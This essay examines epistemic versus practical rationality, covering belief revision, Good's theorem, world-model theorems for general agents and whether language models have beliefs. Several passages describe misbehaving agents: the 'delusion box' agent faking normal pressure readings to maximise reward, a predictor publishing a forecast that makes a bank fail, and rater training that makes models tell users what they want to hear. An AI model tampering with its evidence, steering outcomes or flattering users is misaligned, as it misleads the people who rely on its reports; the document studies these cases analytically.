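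If Emily trusts her eyes and sets *q* at 1, each of the ten children has a 50% chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 for each, so her total Brier penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she sets *q* at 0, she incurs a penalty of 1 for being certain that the child in front of her isn't there. But the other ten will now definitely come out, and she can be certain of that, with no further penalty. In general, her expected penalty is

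(1 − *q*)² + 10 × (*q*/2)(1 − *q*/2)

which is lowest at *q* = 0. An agent that cared only about the overall accuracy of its present credences would therefore deny what it could plainly see. Greaves considered several decision theories for choosing credences and found one that deals well with most puzzles of this kind, but none that gives the intuitive verdict in every case.

Jane Friedman argues that ordinary epistemic norms don't require us to maximise anything. Someone who glances at a desk to find a water bottle could also learn that there is a yellow highlighter in the pencil jar and a coffee cup beside the bottle. If the norms required as much knowledge as possible, it would be wrong to learn only where the bottle is.

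Gélineau thinks these objections treat truth as utilitarians treat happiness, as a good we ought to produce in quantity. On his view, "epistemic value" is only a label for whatever a teleological theory uses to explain justification. The theory can therefore judge each belief only by whether the person formed it in a way likely to make it true. The atheist's future discoveries don't matter on this test, and the children in the summerhouse wouldn't either. Gélineau also doubts that anyone has a mental process just for judging primes, and sees the prime number example as a version of the generality problem. He adds that, on Goldman's theory, people already lack justification if they could have used another reliable process that would have given a different answer. In this case, they could have tried dividing 7 by smaller numbers.

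Berker thinks it is arbitrary to count only a process's direct results. Gélineau's answer removes the arbitrariness but makes the theory much less instrumental. Someone who wants money values a dollar whether it comes today or through a long chain of events. A theory that ignores a belief's effects on other beliefs no longer treats true belief as a goal in that way. Gélineau also says that a teleological theory doesn't try to explain why people should follow epistemic norms. Such a theory may still be a good account of justification, but it doesn't derive the authority of evidence from anyone's goals.

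### Papineau's denial

Papineau argues that there is no distinctively epistemic normativity. Doctors ought to have true beliefs about how to cure diseases, but this is a moral duty. People also have a moral duty to drive carefully, and nobody concludes that driving has its own kind of normativity. On Papineau's view, whenever people ought to pursue the truth, the reason is moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. This view differs slightly from source-instrumentalism because it depends on what is valuable, not on which goals people happen to have.

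It follows that false beliefs are sometimes harmless. John has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. He feels well and is confident that he doesn't have it, so he never takes the simple test that would reveal it. If the truth would only distress him and make no practical difference to anyone, Papineau says John has done nothing wrong. We can still call his belief unjustified, just as we can call a chess move the best one available. But that doesn't mean you ought to play the move if you don't care about winning and a win would badly upset your opponent.

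Papineau also asks how a purely epistemic reason could be weighed against other reasons. If John's risk of error gives him a reason to take the test, we should be able to say how much distress would outweigh it. We seem unable to say this once we set aside every practical harm from the error. If we can't weigh the reason at all, it is hard to see how it bears on what John ought to do.

Some defenders of a separate epistemic standard reply that nobody could have beliefs without it. On their view, sensitivity to a norm of truth is part of what makes a state of mind a belief, just as following the rules is part of what makes a game chess. Papineau responds by imagining a community of "schmelievers". Their mental states track the truth and guide their actions much as beliefs do, but they have no general rule that these states should be true. They can still take care to avoid errors that matter,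 and Papineau sees nothing wrong with their making other errors. He adds that a social practice of requiring true beliefs doesn't show that people ought to follow it.

A more modest reply is that the epistemic standard is still a standard, even if it does not always provide reasons. Bondy describes Alexei, who has good evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Unless he believes that she is faithful, he will treat her coldly and the marriage will end, which he desperately wants to avoid. When she tells him to trust her, he does. His belief is practically rational and epistemically irrational. There is no need to weigh these verdicts against each other, because the first concerns whether the belief helps Alexei get what he wants and the second concerns how well his evidence supports it. Papineau could accept both verdicts and deny only that the epistemic one determines what Alexei should do.

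John's case is also less damaging to evidentialism than it looks, because he avoids getting evidence rather than ignoring evidence he has. Evidentialism doesn't cover investigation, so its defenders could agree that he may skip the test. Papineau acknowledges that all his examples are of this type, and that people may be unable to disregard evidence they already have. But he compares this inability to blinking, which people can't help even if they have bet money that they won't. He thinks ignoring the evidence wouldn't be wrong if nothing of value were at stake.

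### Belief revision by preference and cost

AI researchers face a practical version of this dispute when they decide how a program should revise its beliefs. *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (Doyle, 1992) contrasts a logical conception of rationality, which requires consistent beliefs and sound inferences, with an economic one, which requires choices that best satisfy the agent's preferences. Logic doesn't distinguish useful inferences from worthless ones, so a program guided only by logic could use up its time proving trivialities. Doyle proposed that programs should treat reasoning as a series of choices and perform the inferences with the highest expected utility.

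Doyle applied the same idea to beliefs. Suppose a program believes P and Q, then learns that they aren't both true. Logic permits it to give up P, Q or both. Many AI systems of the time gave up as few beliefs as possible, but he pointed out that logic doesn't justify this rule. If there is a justification, it is economic: beliefs are useful and take effort to replace. By the same reasoning, a program should sometimes leave a contradiction in place because finding and removing it would take too much effort. When it does make a change, it should choose the revision it prefers.

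Doyle distinguishes economically rational belief from wishful thinking. A student who believes she will pass a test because failing would be terrible is comparing the value of passing with the value of failing. An economically rational student compares the value of *believing* she will pass with the value of doubting it, and might decide not to believe it because the belief would lead her to stop studying.

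The pump example shows how this differs from revising beliefs by evidence alone. Suppose the agent believes that its pressure sensor works and that the seal is sound, then learns that at least one of these beliefs is false. Sensors of this type are faulty in 1% of checks and seals are cracked in 5%, independently of each other. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595, so the evidence supports a credence of 0.05/0.0595, or about 0.84, that the seal is cracked.

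Now suppose that giving up the belief in a sound seal would force the agent to rebuild its maintenance plan, a loss of 10 units, while giving up the belief in the sensor would involve no loss. If wrongly trusting the seal would mean a loss of 100 units, keeping that belief has an expected loss of 84, and the agent should give it up. If the evidence is the same but the mistake would mean a loss of only 5, the expected loss is about 4, and the agent should keep the belief and give up its belief in the sensor instead.

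Evidence still matters to Doyle's agent because it affects the expected costs. Doyle also expects a program's preferences between assumptions to change as evidence for one of them builds up. But he concedes that suitable preferences might make any set of beliefs, or any change of belief, economically rational. Without some limit on those preferences, the economic standard can't replace the epistemic standard as a test of a program's beliefs.

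The economic argument is much stronger when it concerns which questions a program should think about and which answers it should store. A pump agent with little memory has good reason not to track every bolt. In the case of the seal, the agent could keep its credence at 0.84 and decide that rebuilding the plan isn't worth 10 units. It would then act just as Doyle's agent does, without believing something its evidence opposes. This is also safer for people who rely on its records. Doyle warns that an artificial agent's preferences can differ from those of its users and designers, and an operator who reads in the log that the seal is sound may have far more than 5 units to lose.

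## When pursuing a goal requires accurate beliefs, and when it does not

Doyle's agent keeps a belief despite contrary evidence if the disadvantages of abandoning it are too great. But getting evidence sometimes uses up nothing the agent values, and I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the agent then has a reason to want the evidence, whatever its goal. Suppose the agent can either act now or first learn the answer to some question in this way. By its current credences, learning first has at least as high an expected utility as acting now, and a higher one if the answer might lead it to a better choice.

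### What the alarm is worth

If the pump agent acts before it hears from the alarm, its best option is to keep the pump running, at an expected cost of 5 units. If it first waits to find out whether the alarm sounds, there are two possibilities:

- The alarm sounds, with probability 0.14, and the agent pays 10 to shut the pump down. This adds 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 to the expected cost.
- The alarm stays silent and the agent keeps the pump running. The probability that the seal is cracked and the alarm silent is 0.005, which adds 0.005 × 100 = 0.5.

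The total is 1.9, so consulting the alarm is worth 5 − 1.9 = 3.1 units.

The proof of Good's theorem compares the maximum of an average with an average of maximums, as Schwarz explains in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. An agent that acts now must pick one action to cover every possible answer, while an agent that learns the answer first can pick the best action for each. The agent that learns first could still pick the same action whatever the answer, so it can't do worse in expectation.

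Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper, both saw this before Good did, according to Torsell (2024) in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to agents that use Jeffrey's rule, such as a pump agent that isn't sure whether it heard the alarm.

### Where Good's theorem fails

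The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalisation, and that observing doesn't affect anything on which the success of its actions depends. Schwarz gives an everyday case in which the last assumption fails. You are choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and prefer the novel for its suspense. If you first read a plot summary that names the villain, you will enjoy the novel less, so you will choose the biography. You are better off not reading the summary, even though it is free. Acquiring information can also leave people worse off because of how others respond, a finding by Hirshleifer that *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites.

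In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger counterexample. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can be in any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance can only narrow the position down to three neighbouring ones. For 60 cents each, you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd and another that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking, your credence in each is 0.5, so you should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. You buy the losing bet at every other position too, so looking is certain to cost you 60 cents.

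This example works only if you can't tell exactly what evidence the glance gave you. If you knew that it had left only 52, 53 and 54 as possible positions, you could work out that the hand was at 53. Some philosophers think people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is far from obvious, so a theorem that depends on that assumption is not a platitude.

The theorem can also fail for agents with a range of credences instead of a single one. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), free information can have negative value for a cautious agent of this kind if the agent has to act on what it learns, but not if it may ignore the information.

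A more practical limit is that the theorem concerns only what the agent expects. Evidence reliably helps an agent only if the agent is roughly right about what the evidence indicates. Suppose an engineer has wired the alarm backwards without telling the agent, so that it sounds for 10% of cracked seals and 90% of sound ones. The agent still expects to save 3.1 units by consulting the alarm, but it will shut the pump down in 86% of checks, nearly always needlessly, and miss 90% of the cracks. Its average cost will be 0.86 × 10 + 0.045 × 100 = 13.1 units, compared with 5 if it had ignored the alarm.

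### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to gather evidence, but doesn't show that it needs an accurate picture of its environment to succeed. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner does its job perfectly without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that all intelligent behaviour might be possible without internal models, because the world can serve as its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that agents that achieve a wide enough range of goals must have internal models.

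In their setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to each possible next state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A world model here is an approximation of all these transition probabilities.

The agent has a *policy*, a rule that selects an action given a goal and everything that has happened so far. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then eventually another. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot to either repair a machine or find an engineer.

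The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. For example, if *δ* is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Unlike the representation theorems, this one requires no axioms about the agent's preferences.

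An investigator can then extract the transition probabilities by giving the policy different goals and recording its first action. Suppose that flushing a blocked filter clears it with probability 0.7. The investigator sets the agent the goal of flushing a blocked filter ten times and gives it a choice of two first actions. If it takes one, it succeeds only if the filter clears at most *r* times, and if it takes the other, only if the filter clears more than *r* times, so its choice is a bet on how often the filter will clear.

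If *r* is 6, the filter has a 65% chance of clearing more than six times, so an optimal agent bets on that. If *r* is 7, the chance of clearing more than seven times is only 38%, so the agent bets on "at most seven". From this switch, the investigator can infer that the probability that a flush clears the filter is between about 0.65 and 0.74, without seeing the agent flush a filter. More attempts narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for other transitions gives a complete model.

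An agent with some failures may switch slightly too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the extracted estimate *P̂* is still limited:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For the filter, with *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,000. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best policy must contain an accurate model if it does so on deep enough goals. However, the bound is weak for rare events. If an action has a 0.001 chance of causing an accident, the error at a depth of 100 could be nearly 0.005, so the agent's policy might not reflect that risk at all.

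An agent doesn't need a model of its environment to pursue simple goals. To reach a state in one step, it needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a useful estimate of these probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at one-step goals.

Pursuing a single long-term goal doesn't require much information about the environment either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full world model would need 1,900 separate probabilities.

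Richens and colleagues tested their method in a randomly generated environment of that size. Their agents failed completely at some goals, violating the theorem's competence assumption. Even so, the average error in the extracted model fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

Later work relaxes the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, provided *δ* is below one half. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent performs well on average over a set of test goals.

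### Accurate in some places only

Few real agents are competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose actions are determined by the current state and goal. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, then for any fixed *δ* below 1 it fails the competence assumption at some deep enough goal.

They therefore assess one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition's probability. If an agent is competent at these goals, with *δ* below 0.5, the error for that transition is at most

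1 / [2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)] + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*)

For the filter, with *n* = 100 and *δ* = 0.01, this is about 0.007, compared with 0.065 under the original bound. The second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the original bound is tighter for an agent that often fails but can manage very deep goals.

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door in a maze at transitions that had passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When sent to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

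The test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or past data. It can therefore confirm that an agent's model is accurate only where people already know the answer.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, restrict the result in another way, to actions the agent can reliably carry out. A competent robot arm must have an accurate model of what happens when it picks up a block within reach, but not of what happens when it grabs at one across the room. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

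### Accuracy without belief or good grounds

These theorems show that an investigator could work out how the environment behaves from the agent's policy. They don't show that the agent uses this information to plan, and Richens and colleagues make no claim about what it knows. An enormous table listing a good action for every goal and history would be competent enough for the theorem to apply. An investigator could extract the transition probabilities from the table, but none of its entries would represent a probability, and it would be odd to say the table had beliefs.

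The theorems also don't show that the agent has good grounds for its model. The bounds compare the extracted model with the true probabilities, without reference to the agent's evidence. If a random number generator had filled in the table correctly by luck, the model would be just as accurate. It would then have the default agent's fault on a much larger scale. Such luck is so unlikely that an accurate model of a complex environment almost certainly comes from training or from the designers' knowledge. But that argument from improbability isn't part of the theorems, and it doesn't settle whether the agent responded to its evidence in the right way.

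An agent can also have an excellent model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly, as the passive agent does with its pump. The extraction method would then underestimate what the agent had learned, since it relies only on the agent's choices.

### Decisions that tolerate inaccurate credences

For some goals, a badly wrong credence does no harm. The pump agent's overconfident credence of 0.9 was harmless because any credence above 0.1 leads to the same decision. Extra evidence can be useless for the same reason. If a shutdown loses 50 units, even an alarm doesn't raise the agent's credence to the threshold for shutting down. The agent will keep the pump running whether or not the alarm sounds, so the alarm has no value for the decision, although taking it into account would still make the agent's credence more accurate.

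This tolerance disappears when an agent faces many different decisions. Suppose the cost of a shutdown each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, and the agent knows the cost before it chooses. If the agent's credence is 0.9 but the evidence supports 0.32, it will choose wrongly whenever the cost is between 32 and 90. Its average loss per day is 50 × (0.9 − 0.32)², or about 17 units. The squared term is the extra Brier penalty expected, given the evidence, from a credence of 0.9. Over this range of decisions, the agent's average loss is therefore proportional to its inaccuracy. The theorem about world models relies on similar variety, because each value of *r* tests the agent's policy against a different threshold.

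### Models that predict only what planning needs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions work best, and some agents also learn a model of their environment to plan with. The model doesn't have to predict everything. Two models are *value-equivalent* if they yield the same expected reward plus expected future value for every policy and every estimate of future value in a given set. A planner that relies only on those totals will make the same choices with either model.

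Suppose a pump that runs for another month has an equal chance of needing no repairs or repairs that cost 40 units. A model that predicts moderate wear and a repair cost of exactly 20 is wrong, since that outcome never occurs. But the expected cost is 20 either way, so if replacing the seal now costs 25, this model and an accurate one both correctly recommend running the pump.

The false model works only for this goal. If the owners decide they must avoid any cost above 30, they should replace the seal, but following the model would still lead them to run the pump. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, uses a similarly selective model. It predicts rewards, future values and MuZero's own choice of moves, but its training doesn't require it to reconstruct the board or screen. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that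 a model has to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose.

Trying to predict everything can make decisions worse. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang et al., 2026) studies agents that write computer programs and must choose which ones are worth running. In one example, each program produces one relevant bit, which records whether it succeeded, and ten irrelevant bits. The first program succeeds 80% of the time, and its irrelevant bits are on 10% of the time. The second succeeds 30% of the time, and its irrelevant bits are on 90% of the time.

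Now suppose a simple model must describe all eleven bits of a program's output with a single rate. The best fit is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or about 0.16, for the first program and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11, or about 0.85, for the second. The model therefore always picks the worse program, but it would pick the better one if it were fitted only to successes. A model with enough capacity to treat the bits separately would avoid the mistake.

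Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic to choose between programs without predicting what happens when they run. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 test pairs, compared with 53–62% for general-purpose language models. They also prove that predicting a run from the same information can't beat the best possible direct choice, though this doesn't mean every direct chooser beats every predictor. ForeCritic answers only one type of question, so its success is consistent with the theorem about general agents.

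A narrower model can also save effort. In a simulated block-moving task, Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of a robot's actions. When the robot's planner considered every action, it found no reward within its limit of four simulations. When it considered only actions that the language model classified as feasible, it found a reward in an average of 2.75 simulations.

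### Acting on inflated estimates

An agent that always acts on its best estimates can keep choosing a worse method. Suppose method A has cleared a blocked pipe in 54 of 90 attempts (60%) and method B in 5 of 10 (50%). If the agent always picks the method with the higher success rate, it may never find out whether B's lower rate was just bad luck.

*Optimistic exploration* avoids this by giving an extra bonus to options the agent has rarely tried. In a common version, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), the agent picks the method with the highest value of

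average + √(2 ln *t* / *k*)

where *t* is the total number of attempts so far and *k* is the number of attempts with that method. After 100 attempts, the scores are:

- A: 0.60 + √(2 × 4.61 / 90) ≈ 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92
- B: 0.50 + √(2 × 4.61 / 10) ≈ 0.50 + 0.96 = 1.46

The agent therefore tries B next, although a success rate of 1.46 is impossible. If B is worse, the agent will learn this by trying it more, which also shrinks B's bonus. After 90 attempts with each method, both bonuses would be about 0.34, so the agent would choose the method with the higher average. Too much optimism corrects itself because it leads the agent to gather evidence, but too much pessimism can last forever because an agent that avoids B learns nothing more about it.

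A UCB1 agent stores the averages of 0.6 and 0.5, which fit its evidence, and uses its inflated scores only to choose, so it doesn't have to believe them. A related method, *optimistic initialisation*, is a clearer case of useful inaccuracy, because the agent starts with a very high estimate for every option and has no separate, more accurate one. In principle, an agent could explore just as well without either method by calculating how much each attempt would improve its later choices, much as we calculated the value of the alarm. Designers use optimism instead because that calculation usually takes too much computation.

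### When the agent can change the evidence

An agent may also do better at its assigned goal by corrupting its own evidence. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a hypothetical *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite the information from its environment before receiving it. Suppose an agent that maintains a pump gets a point each time it receives a pressure reading of "normal". Careful maintenance produces a normal reading in 95% of checks, but the agent can get a perfect score by setting the box to output "normal" every time.

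Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-seeking agent would use the box, and that an agent that wanted to predict its observations would too, since a constant signal is easy to predict. But an agent that wanted knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn about the world from signals it wrote itself.

The reward-seeking agent needs an accurate belief about what the box does in order to choose it. It can also avoid false beliefs about the pump if it remembers setting the box, because it can then recognise that the readings are worthless and rely on its records, though this leaves it ignorant about the pump. Choosing the box is consistent with Good's theorem, which covers only information that comes without a penalty. This agent loses a point whenever a genuine reading is abnormal, just as the reader of the plot summary loses the suspense. Russell and Norvig advise scoring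 the state of the environment, which here would be the actual pressure. That would remove the incentive to choose the box if designers could measure the pressure in a way the agent couldn't alter.

A predictor whose only goal is accuracy can cause harm, because its predictions can affect the events they describe. Suppose a predictor publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 0.5 or less, the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it publishes anything higher, customers withdraw their money and the bank is certain to fail. Forecasts of 0.1 and 1 would both be correct, but the expected Brier penalty would be 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 for the first and 0 for the second. A predictor designed only to minimize its expected penalty would therefore publish 1 and cause the bank to fail.

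Each forecast fits the evidence about what would happen if the predictor published it, so the epistemic standard doesn't favour either. The squared penalty is strictly proper, but that guarantees honest forecasts only if the forecasts don't influence the outcome. As in the case of the children in the summerhouse, an agent pursuing accuracy benefits from making the world easier to predict. Stuart Armstrong has proposed hiding some forecasts at random and scoring the predictor only on those, so that it has nothing to gain from influencing people.

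### Active inference

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, puts gaining information and achieving goals into one objective. An agent of this kind has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. It also represents its preferences as probabilities, giving higher ones to the observations it wants. It chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which we can write as

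*G* = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

The first term measures how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden states. The second is the average logarithm of the probabilities that represent the agent's preferences, so plans likely to produce the observations it wants have a lower *G*.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Active Inference* with a T-shaped maze where an agent may find cheese or get a shock. It can go left, go right, or first visit a cue. The cue provides no cheese, but the agent learns from it which way to go without risking a shock. The first term favours visiting the cue, and the second favours going to the cheese afterwards. When the agent has nothing left to learn, the first term is zero and the agent pursues only what it prefers.

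Wilson and colleagues conclude that such agents are instrumentally rational, because they pursue preferred outcomes given their beliefs. They also call the agents epistemically rational, because they reduce uncertainty when this should improve their later performance. But the information-gain term rewards learning about the hidden states whether or not it improves performance. Listening to the pump alarm has an expected gain of about 0.12 bits (a fair coin toss gives one bit). This gain is the same whether the loss from a shutdown is 10 units, which makes the alarm worth 3.1 units, or 50 units, which makes it worth nothing. The effort the agent puts into gathering useless information then depends on how strong its preferences are.

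Seeking information is also different from believing what the evidence supports. Active inference agents update their beliefs by an approximation to conditionalisation, but the result depends on the model they start with. Wilson and colleagues say that an agent is guaranteed to be rational given its model, and they attribute any apparent irrationality to mistaken beliefs, wrong assumptions or unusual preferences. By the epistemic standard, a belief that the evidence doesn't support is itself irrational. An active inference agent that had misread its records and believed alarms were more common with intact seals than with cracked ones would still seek out the alarm, but would think a crack less likely each time it sounded.

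## Whether AI systems have beliefs that can be rational

An active inference agent has something close to beliefs because its designers build probabilities into it. Developers do not build beliefs into a large language model. They train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word), then usually train it further to hold conversations and follow instructions. If the resulting model has no beliefs, the epistemic and doxastic standards do not apply to it.

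*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways of not being rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she violates norms that apply to her, whereas a toaster is *arational* because no such norms apply to it. Before we can call a language model's beliefs irrational, we have to show that norms of rationality apply to the model.

We may be able to judge whether an agent is instrumentally rational without deciding whether it has beliefs. Russell and Norvig, for example, can call their vacuum cleaner rational by comparing its score with those of other possible agents. But if instrumental rationality means choosing suitable means *given one's beliefs*, something has to play the role of beliefs. Otherwise, we could say how well the overconfident pump agent's choices turn out on average, but not that it made a sensible choice based on a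 bad credence.

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think. They claim that a model that thought would have to be mostly rational, but that its inferences would be bad, because its premises would be about patterns of words and wouldn't support conclusions about the world. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that making bad inferences is still thinking, so if models are irrational in this way, they think. A teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong still takes the student to have made one.

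Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if models think, they are arational thinkers, whose thoughts follow one another only by association. They hold that one can change how a model moves from one thought to another only in the ways one would change an association, not an inference. Models can change their answers when users correct them, which seems to count against this view unless such changes are also a kind of association.

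### Three accounts of belief

On *representational* accounts, believing that a seal is cracked means having an internal state that represents it as cracked and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey the evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and find a strong case that they at least represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers used *probes*, separate programs that predict something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), to identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

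On *interpretive* accounts, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour, regardless of its internal states. Coding agents are a promising case, because they divide a task into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when a test fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass. However, Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that models have stable dispositions to act is inconclusive. An agent's goals come from its user's instructions, and it may start each session with no memory of the last.

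Some researchers think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and that the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The choice between these replies affects whether a model counts as rational. If each conversation creates a separate agent, then when a model gives contradictory answers in two conversations, two agents disagree and neither need be inconsistent.

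On *dispositional* accounts, a belief is a pattern of tendencies. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think in certain ways, whatever mechanism in the brain is responsible. Because Schwitzgebel includes conscious experiences such as surprise, his account makes genuine machine belief depend on machine consciousness, which he expects to remain in dispute for a long time. He therefore defines belief\*, which leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a language model has the belief\* that P if:

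- it consistently affirms P when someone asks about it directly;
- it often affirms P when P is relevant to something else it is writing about;
- it rarely denies P or its obvious consequences, or claims not to know;
- it usually draws obvious conclusions from P and its other beliefs\* when they matter to its answer;
- these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against P.

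In early 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models probably had the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent when he asked it which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models are much more reliable, but there are still things any model has no belief\* about, and Schwitzgebel thinks no sharp boundary separates these from the things it has beliefs\* about.

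The five conditions for belief\* do not specify how a belief\* arises, so a model could meet them all because of excellent evidence or because of an accident in training. Knowing that a model has a belief\* is therefore enough to ask whether the evidence supports what the model affirms, but judging whether the belief\* is doxastically rational also requires knowing what it is based on.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

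Researchers can't easily measure a model's credences by offering it bets, since it can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. They can, however, inspect and alter its activations far more easily than they could a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look for beliefs inside the model. They propose four conditions, which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

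- *Accuracy*: the state distinguishes true sentences from false ones on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers.
- *Coherence*: the state is consistent across negations, combinations and rephrasings of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read the state in the same way whatever the subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to produce its output.

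Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found states that met the accuracy condition on the original sentences but failed the coherence condition. A state that registered only how well "Paris" goes with "capital of France", regardless of the word "not", would produce this kind of result. It would be wrong about the negation of every sentence it got right, so it would score 50% on an equal mixture of plain sentences and their negations.

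Coherence isn't sufficient either. A state that tracked an imaginary world would be coherent but often wrong about ours. A state can also be accurate without being used. If Othello-GPT's activations had merely recorded the moves so far, a powerful probe could have learned the rules and computed the board itself. The researchers ruled this out by altering the activations and showing that the model's predictions depended on the state.

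There is some evidence against uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models can separate truth from falsehood differently even for closely related sentences, such as affirmative and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein think better tools might still reveal a more complicated kind of uniformity. They leave open whether any state in a language model meets all four conditions.

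Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, which would have been closer to the epistemic standard. A model trained on misleading text could have reasonable beliefs that were false. They chose accuracy partly because it is much easier to test. But if only accurate and coherent states count as beliefs, a model's beliefs are accurate and coherent by definition. They reduce this problem by treating coherence as a matter of degree and requiring accuracy only on easy questions, so a model can still have irrational beliefs about harder ones.

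### Which models coherence norms apply to

Hofweber and colleagues grant that language models represent the world, but argue that a representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. For example, someone who falsely believes that they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, but someone who only imagines it is not.

A *pretrained* model, which has learned only to predict text, doesn't seem to have any states that this standard applies to. Its states succeed if they help it predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world might sometimes help more than a true one. Requiring the model to be consistent would also conflict with its task, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions, unlike the world people learn from.

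Further training can give a language model's states the function of being true, for example if human raters reward the model for truthful answers. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect. So might training it on text that developers selected for being true, though not on text that just happened to be true. Once the model's states have this function, coherence norms apply to them, because inconsistent beliefs can't all be true and Joyce's accuracy argument for probabilism applies to the model's credences as it does to ours.

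One objection is that a state can acquire the function of being true as a means to something else. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in many areas. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that its developers pretrained it to predict them. Hofweber and colleagues avoid the simple form of this fallacy, since they accept that a pretrained model might build a picture of the world. But some of the model's states might still have the function of being true because truth helped it predict text, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped animals survive.

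In the further training, raters reward what they believe is true, which isn't always what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If the raters' approval is the real standard, the training hasn't given the model's states the aim that Hofweber and colleagues require.

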